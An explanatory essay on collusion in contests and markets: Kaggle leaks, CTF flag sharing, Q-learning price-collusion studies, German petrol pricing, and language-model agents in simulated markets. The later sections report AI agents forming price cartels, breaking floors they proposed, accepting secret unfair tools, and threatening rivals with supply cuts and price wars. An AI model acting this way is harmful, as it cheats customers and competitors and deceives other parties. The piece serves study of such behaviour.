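Leakage happens when test answers, or information that reveals them, reach contestants before scoring. One team may find a leak and keep it secret, someone may publish it, or a group of rivals may share it among themselves. Only the rivals are colluding, although all three can ruin a ranking.

Leaks often come from careless preparation of the data. In a contest to identify fish ponds from satellite data, the organisers had apparently sorted the examples by answer, with all the 0s before all the 1s, before dividing them into training and test sets. A contestant could read the answers from the order of the examples without building a model. The user BigZ described the flaw on Zindi's forum in *Critical Data Leakage* (2026), the day after the contest opened, and warned that it allowed anyone to get a perfect score. In an earlier Zindi contest, on mapping the plastic covers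 used in farming, a contestant got a perfect score from unshuffled identification numbers and then disclosed the problem in *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024), six days before the deadline.

Publishing a leak removes the advantage of those who already knew about it and gives the organiser a chance to repair the data. But if the organiser does nothing, the contest rewards whoever exploits the leak best. The earlier warning was more useful because it left the organisers two months to act.

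Suspicion of cheating can persist after a host replaces the data. A forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, describes a Kaggle contest whose host had voided all submissions after malpractice and issued a new dataset. A public program that blended earlier submissions then scored about 0.95, and 260 people had scores above 0.9. The poster suspected that the new data had leaked too, but was guessing from the scores. Copying a public program, which is not collusion, may also give contestants similar high scores.

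### The PetFinder case

The best-known Kaggle leak came from a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site. Contestants had to predict from a pet's online listing how quickly someone would adopt it, and the site planned to use the winning methods to help shelters write better listings. PetFinder.my (2019) announced in April that about 2,000 teams had competed for prizes totalling 100,000 ringgit. BestPetting, a three-person team, won the top prize of $10,000.

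Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had come sixth, discovered that the winners had cheated. He was reading their code closely because he had volunteered to help the site use the winning programs. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained answers to the test set, probably by collecting them automatically from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had hidden them in its program in encoded form. The program decoded them through layers of functions with ordinary names such as "process", and used them for only some of the pets so that the score would not look too good.

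Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers the team would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Vice reports that the team actually scored 0.912 out of 1 and that its program used a stolen answer for one pet in ten. These figures are hard to reconcile, because correcting a random tenth of the predictions would raise a score of 0.43 to only about 0.49 on the contest's measure of agreement. Either the program used many more of the answers or 0.912 was not its contest score. The answers hidden in the code are much stronger evidence of cheating than the score.

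Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one member, Pavel Pleskov, who appeared from the evidence to be mainly responsible. Pleskov lost his job at the software company H2O.ai and his title of Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank. He apologised on the team's behalf and said he intended to return the prize money. He wrote that he had cared about ranking points, not the money.

In Kaggle's PetFinder contest, one team found leaked answers and kept them to itself. Its three members worked together, but Kaggle scored them as one contestant, and there is no sign that they shared the answers with a rival team, so they cheated without colluding. If they had given the answers to a second team, the same hidden code in both programs might have exposed them sooner.

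The private leaderboard did not expose the cheating, because the stolen answers covered the data it used. The rules required winners to license their code as open source, but Minixhofer pointed out that they did not have to publish it. He wanted Kaggle to require publication. Other contestants could then have looked for the trick. It was discovered only because one volunteer kept working on the programs for months.

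### Flag sharing in hacking contests

In many capture-the-flag hacking contests, each challenge hides a short secret text called a flag. A team that breaks into the target program or solves the puzzle finds the flag and submits it for points. The flag proves that somebody solved the challenge, but not that the team submitting it did. Two rival teams can divide the challenges between them and exchange flags, so that each gets credit for both teams' work. BYUCTF, Brigham Young University's contest, issued bans for flag sharing in 2026.

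Flags in capture-the-flag contests are much easier to share than most other contest work. A contestant who receives a rival's code may still have to run it and disguise where it came from, but a flag takes seconds to copy. Honest solvers may also all submit the same text, so identical answers are not evidence of collusion unless the organiser has given each team a different flag.

The scoring rule affects how much a team loses by sharing. If each challenge is worth a fixed number of points, a team that gives away a flag keeps all its points and loses only some of its lead over the recipient. Many contests instead reduce a challenge's value as more teams solve it. If one more solver lowers the value from 400 points to 390, a team that gives away the flag loses 10 points and the recipient gains 390. If two teams swap such flags, each still gains a net 380 points, so falling values discourage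 one-sided gifts much more than they discourage exchanges.

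## Learning algorithms that coordinate without messages

Pricing programs that learn by trial and error can settle on prices far above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. In simulations, some answer a rival's price cut with a price war, so their high prices fit the definition of collusion that requires reward and punishment. Others keep prices just as high because they learned poorly and overlook profitable cuts. Economists disagree about whether either is likely in real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose where every local competitor seemed to have adopted pricing software.

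### Price competition as a scored game

A market is a contest in which each seller's score is its profit. In each period all sellers set their prices at the same moment, customers choose what to buy, and the same sellers then play again. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested learning programs in a standard model of such a market. Seller *i*, charging price *pᵢ*, sells the quantity

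*qᵢ* = exp((*a* − *pᵢ*)/*μ*) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((*a* − *pⱼ*)/*μ*)],

where the sum runs over all sellers, *a* is the quality of their products and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The smaller *μ* is, the more readily customers switch to a cheaper product. The seller's profit is (*pᵢ* − *c*)*qᵢ*, where *c* is the cost of a unit. The main experiments had two sellers, with *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *μ* = 1/4, which gives these profits:

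| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| The first charges 1.66, the second 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes their combined profit, but either seller could earn more for one period by undercutting the other. The sellers therefore face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threshold weight on the next period's profit for sustaining the monopoly price is (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set the weight at 0.95.

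They measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the sellers' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Two sellers that each earn 0.320 have a profit gain of 0.097/0.114, or 0.85.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Each seller in the experiment used its own Q-learning program, which starts with no information about demand or its rival. The program chooses among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory holds only the two prices from the previous period, and each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs is a state. For every state and every price it could charge next, the program stores an estimate of the profit it will earn from then on, with later profits counting for less. The table of estimates has 225 × 15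 = 3,375 entries.

After each period the program receives its reward, which is the profit it made, and updates the one entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new state).

α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.34 and the best estimate in the new state is 6.20. The bracketed term is 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.23, so the estimate rises to about 6.03.

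A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never test whether another price was better, so it must also explore by sometimes picking a price at random. The probability of a random pick in each period starts at 1 and falls as e^(−βt), where *t* counts the periods. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the program still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million.

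The state includes the rival's last price, so the program can learn to respond to it, though the code does not specify how. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy in a stable environment if it explores enough. That guarantee fails here because each program's rival is also changing, so only a simulation could show how the two would end up behaving.

### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as finished once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions met this criterion. The average profit gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 for every combination, and 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely. In that setting, both prices became constant in 64% of sessions, though often at different levels for the two sellers.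 In the other sessions, prices moved in short cycles.

In about half the sessions, each program was making the best possible response to the other, and on average the programs fell short of the best response by only 0.2% of profit, so they were not simply failing to find a more profitable lower price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, prices came close to the competitive level. Lowering the weight on the next period's profit to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices alone could account for 0.12 of that.

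Adding sellers weakened collusion without ending it. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Part of the drop came from poorer learning, because a third seller expands each program's table to about 50,000 entries. With more exploration, three sellers reached about 0.75. Unequal costs reduced the profit gain only modestly, to 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. Collusion weakened most when a seller entered and left the market at random. The profit gain then fell below 0.6, punishments became mild, and cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

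### A forced price cut

In a simulation, researchers can force a seller to cut its price and observe how a rival responds, which investigators can seldom do in a real market. Calvano and colleagues waited until two programs had settled on high prices, then made one undercut the other for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then went back to following their own estimates.

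When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and a short price war followed. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the undercut program dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Both prices then rose gradually, usually returning to their old levels within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically by 3–4%.

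After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices below the forced price in the next period. This looks like punishment and would not be expected from a system that was merely drifting back to its resting point after a disturbance. Punishment was also harsher in settings where the profit gain was higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

None of the programs learned to punish price cuts forever, the threat theorists usually assume. While both programs are still exploring, one will eventually cut its price by accident, and permanent punishment would then keep them both at low prices. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to their usual prices from all 225 states.

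A seller that maximises only current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, so a price cut in reply is not always a punishment. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) therefore compares Q-learning programs with such a seller, which in the same pricing game would lower its price by 29–44% of the rival's cut. The programs responded to a forced cut by lowering their prices by 130% of its size, and the forced cut lost money, so the programs were punishing it.

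### Slow learning and matched programs

The most practical objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 16 years if a period lasts ten minutes. *Artificial Collusion* points out that firms would gain nothing they care about on such a timescale. If a firm gives each period's profit 0.95 times the weight of the previous period's, profit 100 periods ahead counts for less than 1% of profit today, so the firm would have little reason to experiment for hundreds of thousands of periods.

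Calvano and colleagues reply that the programs started to raise profits long before they settled, and that firms could train them in simulation first. Simulated training helps only if a program can use what it learned against one rival when it faces another. To test this, the researchers gave trained programs new partners and switched off random exploration. The average profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of the coordination had depended on the particular partner. The gain then recovered to slightly below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore helps, but if each period lasts ten minutes, retraining could still take more than a year.

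*Artificial Collusion* notes that the sellers also used the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and started at the same moment. Competing firms might need an explicit agreement to arrange that. The paper also reports that Q-learning earns less than the first alternative pricing rule, which would give a firm a reason to switch.

However, firms might arrive at suitable settings separately. In the model of *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), each firm chooses how much its program explores based on its own profit. Collusion still emerges, but it is weaker because the firms explore more than would be best for them jointly. Both firms in that model use Q-learning, whereas *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* pairs a learning program with a seller that follows a simple fixed rule. The fixed rule gives the learner a stable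 environment in which it can learn to cooperate fully. Such rules can raise prices in markets of up to five sellers, where learning programs typically fail to collude by themselves. When the products are close substitutes, the same pairing produces aggressive price cycles instead.

Results also depend on the order of play and the type of algorithm. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* has Q-learning sellers set prices in turn. They reach collusive equilibria when only a few prices are available, and with more prices they increasingly end up in cycles that are still above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that some other learning rules lead to competition in certain markets where sellers choose quantities rather than prices. The evidence for Q-learning therefore does not automatically apply to the software that firms buy,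 and firms rarely disclose how that software works.

### High prices without punishment

A program can also keep its price high by mistake. It may have tried a low price mainly when its rival's price was also low, so it earned little and now underestimates how profitable the low price can be. As the program explores less, it stops trying that price and never learns that it would now be profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this kind of imperfect exploration could produce what looks like collusion. They observed it among programs that operate batteries, which quickly learned to make seemingly collusive decisions. They also found that a regulator could improve outcomes in such a market by intervening while the programs are learning.

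Programs without memory provide the clearest examples, since they cannot punish anything. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that in a class of pricing games, such programs should reach the competitive outcome if they explore for long enough. The time required grows extremely fast as the programs put more weight on future profit, and prices can stay high in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues found only small profit gains without memory, but in a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, learning sellers restricted their output even more without memory than with it. The size of the effect therefore varies with the set-up.

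In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit those that seem collusive but keep prices high by mistake, so better software might sometimes lower prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes in theory between two ways Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices. One is "naive collusion", which is generally not an equilibrium because a firm could gain by changing its price. The other is a set of strategies that punish defection forever, which are an equilibrium if firms care enough about the future.

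High prices can even be an equilibrium without mistakes or punishment. In the model of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, firms choose formulas that set their price based on a rival's price, and some firms can change prices more often than others. Simple formulas of this kind can raise prices even though every firm is competing. If one of the two sellers in the table above commits to matching the other's price immediately, the other can no longer win customers by undercutting, because both will charge whatever price it picks. Its best choice is therefore the monopoly price, 1.92, even without an agreement or the threat of a price war.

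### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to the stations in 2017, according to trade publications. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues used the database to study how margins changed at every German station between January 2016 and December 2018.

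No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from the stations' behaviour. For each station, they found the week in which each of several pricing habits changed most sharply. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. Most of these changes happened in the middle of 2017.

Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters often subsidises new technology. The journal article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), reached the same main conclusion as the working paper, but the figures changed between the two versions. Two of its authors, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised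 the later figures.

| | Working paper of 2021 | Later version, as summarised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Habits examined | Number and size of price changes; speed of response to rivals | Number of price changes; speed of response to rivals; response to oil prices and to local weather |
| Stations classed as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
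| Rise where all stations in a small market adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The differences between markets are more informative than the averages. In the working paper, a station with no competitor in its postcode had no significant increase in margin after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre if both did. Better demand prediction alone should have helped a lone station too, so the pattern suggests that adoption weakened competition. It is also evidence against the possibility that adopting brands simply raised prices everywhere at the same time.

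Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests a gradual change. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting would not be profitable. But a year contains only about 53,000 ten-minute periods, far fewer than Calvano's programs usually needed. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned faster or had a head start. Clark and Ershov say that such programs begin by training on past prices and sales.

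The study cannot show how the software kept margins high. An immediate matching cut could be a learned punishment or the result of a simple matching formula that someone wrote. Assad and colleagues did not know which program any station used. If two neighbours bought the same one, its supplier might have been coordinating their prices, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel than to two programs learning separately. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms. The fall in the share of adopters from 30% to 20% shows how much the classification depends on the habits chosen, although the result for markets where every station adopted barely changed.

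*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studied a more deliberate method, in which online merchants use repricing tools with price-resetting strategies to get competitors to raise their own prices. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a merchant adopted such a strategy. The resulting price cycles were rare, even among products that had at least one merchant with a repricing tool.

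### Two against a third

Sellers who collude on price can all gain, because the money comes from their customers. In a game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, two players have no reason to collude, because one can gain only what the other loses. With three players, any two can gain at the expense of the third.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, each name one of the other two in every round. If two players name each other, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each player gets a third of a point. Players who choose at random average a third of a point per round. If A and B always name each other, their combined average rises from 2/3 to 1, and C gets nothing whichever player C names.

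This alliance holds without punishment. A would get half a point by naming C instead of B if C had named A, and a third otherwise, so A never gains by defecting. Learning programs could in principle form such an alliance by accident. If A and B happen to name each other, both earn more than usual, so both rate that choice higher next time. The alliance is less secure if partners can negotiate their shares. C could offer A 0.6 of the point, B could then offer A 0.7, and so on. However the point is divided, at least one player has a share that the other two could take and split.

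Financial trading is similar because every gain on a trade is somebody else's loss. Tran and Yu tested learning programs in a standard market model where two informed traders know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker that sees only the total of all orders raises the price when that total rises. Large orders therefore move the price against the trader who places them. When the informed traders compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit of the asset's value. If they colluded, each would order 0.53 and earn an eighth more. The extra profit comes from the market maker if its pricing formula is fixed, and from the random traders if it adjusts the formula to break even.

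Tran and Yu found that Q-learning traders reduced their orders 86% of the way from the competitive size to the collusive one. When they forced one trader to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a normal period's profit. Programs that gave no weight to the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, placed even smaller orders. The cause was poor learning. Random orders from other traders sometimes made a large order look unprofitable, and the programs then abandoned large orders. The effect disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

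The same kind of algorithm punished defectors when it set prices but not when it traded, although its results looked collusive in both cases, so the profit gain alone cannot show whether an algorithm punishes defectors. Tran and Yu found the same ambiguity when they used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to set prices. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never to punish. Against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match each cut. Two copies of either trained model earned a profit gain of 0.96 when they played each other. When one copy was forced to cut its price, the other responded only if the model had been trained against the undercutter, and matching made the cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival. Q-learning programs, which try every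 price, eventually learned to wage one, but the language models rarely tried it and so did not learn to.

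## Language models that compete in simulated markets

Language models can hold prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without training in those markets. When they can message each other, some openly propose to fix prices. The arrangements are often weak. Prices fall when the sellers differ in patience or information, and few models punish a price cut. In the best-known contest, one model proposed a price floor and then immediately undercut it.

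### What a language model starts with

Unlike a Q-learning program, which has to learn about its market from scratch, a language model has already trained on a vast amount of text. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that this text includes textbook accounts of how a few sellers compete. A language model also takes instructions in ordinary words. In Tran and Yu's experiments, which ran for 60 to 200 periods, the prompt described the market, gave total profit as the goal and showed the model recent results along with its own last note. The model replied with an action and a new note. Nobody retrained it between periods, so it could react to a rival only through the results and note in its prompt.

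Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, and prices again settled above the competitive level. They also varied the prompt. According to Keppo and colleagues, the wording affected how far prices rose, but prices stayed above that level under every version. The result also held when one seller's product was better than the other's and when demand fluctuated at random. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore make a market more or less collusive, perhaps without meaning to.

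### Sellers that differ

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are an easy case for collusion. Keppo and colleagues studied sellers that were less alike. Their main seller was DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They showed it its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. As a check, they confirmed that the model came within 5% of the monopoly price when it was alone in a one-period market, and within 5% of the competitive price when it had a rival.

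| The two sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more access to past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |

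Most of these results fit the theory of repeated games. A seller that puts little weight on later profit has no reason not to undercut its rival, and one that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably tell when to punish undercutting. The difference in model size did not weaken collusion because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, although they took much longer to settle on a price.

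However, a 10% rise with a short-sighted partner may not be collusion, because one patient seller that keeps its price high can raise both prices without any understanding between them. In Calvano's market, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. If one seller always charges 1.92, a rival that maximizes only its current profit does best at 1.66, which is 13% above the competitive price.

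Keppo and colleagues explain the Q-learner results by saying that a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's pricing signals. The length of the simulation may matter as much, because they looked for sustained collusion over only 1,000 periods and a Q-learner usually needs hundreds of thousands.

### Why three sellers raised prices more than two

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient sellers. Prices rose by 36% with three sellers, more than with two, but by only 11% with four and 3% with five. Three sellers may have raised prices more than two partly because a cartel of three has more room to do so. An extra seller lowers the competitive price and, where products differ, raises the price that a monopolist would charge for all of them. The last three columns below show this for Calvano's market, extended to more sellers.

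| Patient sellers | Rise that Keppo and colleagues found | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Largest useful rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.92 | 31% |
| 3 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 54% |
| 5 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 60% |

If the language models' market was similar, two sellers moved about 70% of the way from competition to monopoly, three about 80%, four 20% and five 5%. On that measure, three sellers colluded about as well as two, and collusion fell sharply with four.

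The patience threshold does not obviously explain a break between three and four sellers. For identical sellers who share a monopoly profit, it rises only from 2/3 to 3/4, and a seller with a long horizon may be above both. More likely, the sellers have trouble finding a common price without talking. Three sellers took clearly longer than two to converge, and four took longer still and held their prices less steadily. Five had not converged when the experiment ended, though they might have done so later.

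### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices are evidence of collusion only if something would deter sellers from cutting them. According to Tran and Yu, earlier researchers studying language models inferred punishment for price cuts from how one seller's price followed the other's past price, or from what the models wrote and how they behaved after researchers planted a plan in their notes. Tran and Yu instead force a price cut, as they did with Q-learners.

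Tran and Yu copy a running market, including every seller's history, notes and upcoming random draws, then make one seller in the copy cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, its response is 1, meaning that it matched the whole cut. As before, they count a response as punishment only if it exceeds the 29–44% expected from a seller that maximises only its current profit, and if the cut is not profitable.

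The test can detect punishment. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was told to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut with a period at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72, and the forced cut lost money. But of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished price cuts.

Many of the others priced by a fixed rule. To expose such rules, Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which is like switching to another currency and should not affect how collusive a strategic seller is. Without the instruction to punish, Qwen3-8B set prices 186% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in the original currency and 98% of the way in the new one. An observer who saw only the second figure would have mistaken its pricing for that of a nearly perfect cartel. A still smaller untrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, charged so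 far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

GPT-5.2 was the only model that punished price cuts. Tran and Yu tested it with the prompt of Fish and colleagues, and on average it matched a forced 10% cut in full. However, only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel, which weakens the evidence for one. Its average price was above the monopoly level, but its profit was only 27% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and it was unclear whether the forced cuts were profitable. With the same prompt, another model, gpt-oss-20b, priced close to the competitive level and matched only 23% of a cut.

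A model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for the test. Keppo and colleagues note that their patient sellers wrote about avoiding destructive price wars, which sounds like fear of punishment, but Tran and Yu found that most models that write about price wars never wage one.

Keppo and colleagues reply that buyers pay the same high price whether the sellers fear retaliation or follow a crude rule, and that a competition authority cannot read executives' minds either. This is a good reason to measure prices, but the right remedy depends on whether high prices result from a threat of punishment or a misreading of the market. If a seller follows a crude rule, a rival can also undercut it without provoking a response.

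### Competing agents that accept secret tools

In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer acted as sellers whose only goal was to maximise profit over the trading session. They had a chat channel that they could use or ignore, and they repeatedly used it to form cartels and set price floors. One seller proposed that everyone ask 63, the highest bid on offer, in the next round and that nobody undercut.

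In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) separated the decision to acquire such a channel from what agents do with it. They used two four-player games instead of a market. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Two partners can gain by never challenging each other's bluffs. In Cleanup, players compete for apples but must also clean a river to keep the apples growing, and they can briefly freeze a rival.

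The researchers offered an agent a tool to use with a partner of its choice, either a private channel between them or a set of secret hints for both. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

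Those refusals depended on the offer's language about unfairness. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer described as unfair and accepted the neutral one. A model that isn't told a tool harms others may not realize that it does, so accepting the neutral offer is less damning than accepting the one described as unfair.

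The near-universal acceptance is also hard to interpret, because the same ten models accepted fair tools, open to every player, at least 95% of the time. They may accept almost any tool they are offered. Qwen2.5-72B was the only model that accepted every fair tool and refused every unfair one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds.

One model that refuses to collude can prevent much of the collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused, as its partner, so only 3% of its attempted alliances formed. When four small models did form alliances and play on, members coordinated against the others and opened lasting gaps in score. When the models had hints, some of this coordination was obedience, since the hints in Liar's Bar told partners to challenge everyone's bluffs except each other's.

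### Vending-Bench Arena

The richest examples of messages between rivals come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its benchmark Vending-Bench 2, one agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance, and a model's headline score is the average over five such runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

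In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, each agent has its own machine at the same location, and the agents can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Customers almost always buy the cheapest product, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Agents can report rivals to the management, but colluders had little to fear from the organiser in the July round, because every report got the same automatic reply and nothing else happened (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026).

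The instructions reward both profit and rank. Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, describes a goal of maximising profit at all costs, which concerns the agent's own balance. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the prompt as also saying that only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and that "the others will be shut down". Continuing therefore depends on rank. If every seller keeps to a price floor, all their balances rise but their ranks need not change. An agent trying to rank first does better to agree on a floor and then break it.

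In the July round, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. For every three customers, three sellers who split the sales equally at $2.15 make 65 cents each, while a seller who wins all three at $2.14 makes $1.92.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

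Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel with agreed prices of $2.50 and $3.00, Claude World reports. Inc. identifies the rivals as Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Andon Labs later saw Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview form cartels too. An early version of Mythos Preview also made a competitor dependent on it for stock, and threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices.

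In May 2026 Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than these models, and had dropped the other misconduct. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed price, telling one that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves". Cartels hold together by punishing members that break the agreement, and these threats are an attempt to do that, although Tran and Yu's results are a reason to check whether a model would carry out its threats.

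Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in an earlier test. Because five runs are few, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models formed cartels at the same underlying rate, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, and the share of its emails that proposed coordination was more than twice as high.

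Fable 5 colluded but finished behind both rivals, and Opus 4.8, which also colluded, had earlier lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. A seller outside a cartel can profit from it by charging slightly less than the members, which may have helped GPT-5.5 in the runs where it refused to join. The models also differed in business skill. Opus 4.8 overpaid suppliers, fell for scams and left its machine mostly empty.

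The July round set Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol finished first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Press reports often confuse Opus 5's Arena score with its average balance of $11,182 in Vending-Bench 2, a record for that test, in which it ran a machine alone, as TechFeed reports. Both TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) give the $11,182 as a result of the competition.

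A reader who mistakenly thinks Opus 5 won will conclude that the worst behaviour earned the most. The winner was Sol, which broke two truces across all runs, while Opus 5 broke 11 and Kimi K3 broke one. Over six Arena runs, Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. However, Sol also broke the price floor it had proposed.

These rounds are not directly comparable because each had different rivals, and a model can form a cartel only if a rival accepts its offer. Changes in training may matter too. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) links Opus 4.8's weak results to Anthropic's removal of a training stage meant to build business skills. The same change might help explain why Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels.

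### Playing the ruthless businessman

One objection is that these models are playing a role. Their training data includes many stories about ruthless traders, they are prompted to make as much money as possible, and they can often detect that the customers aren't real. People similarly bluff in board games even if they would never cheat a shopkeeper.

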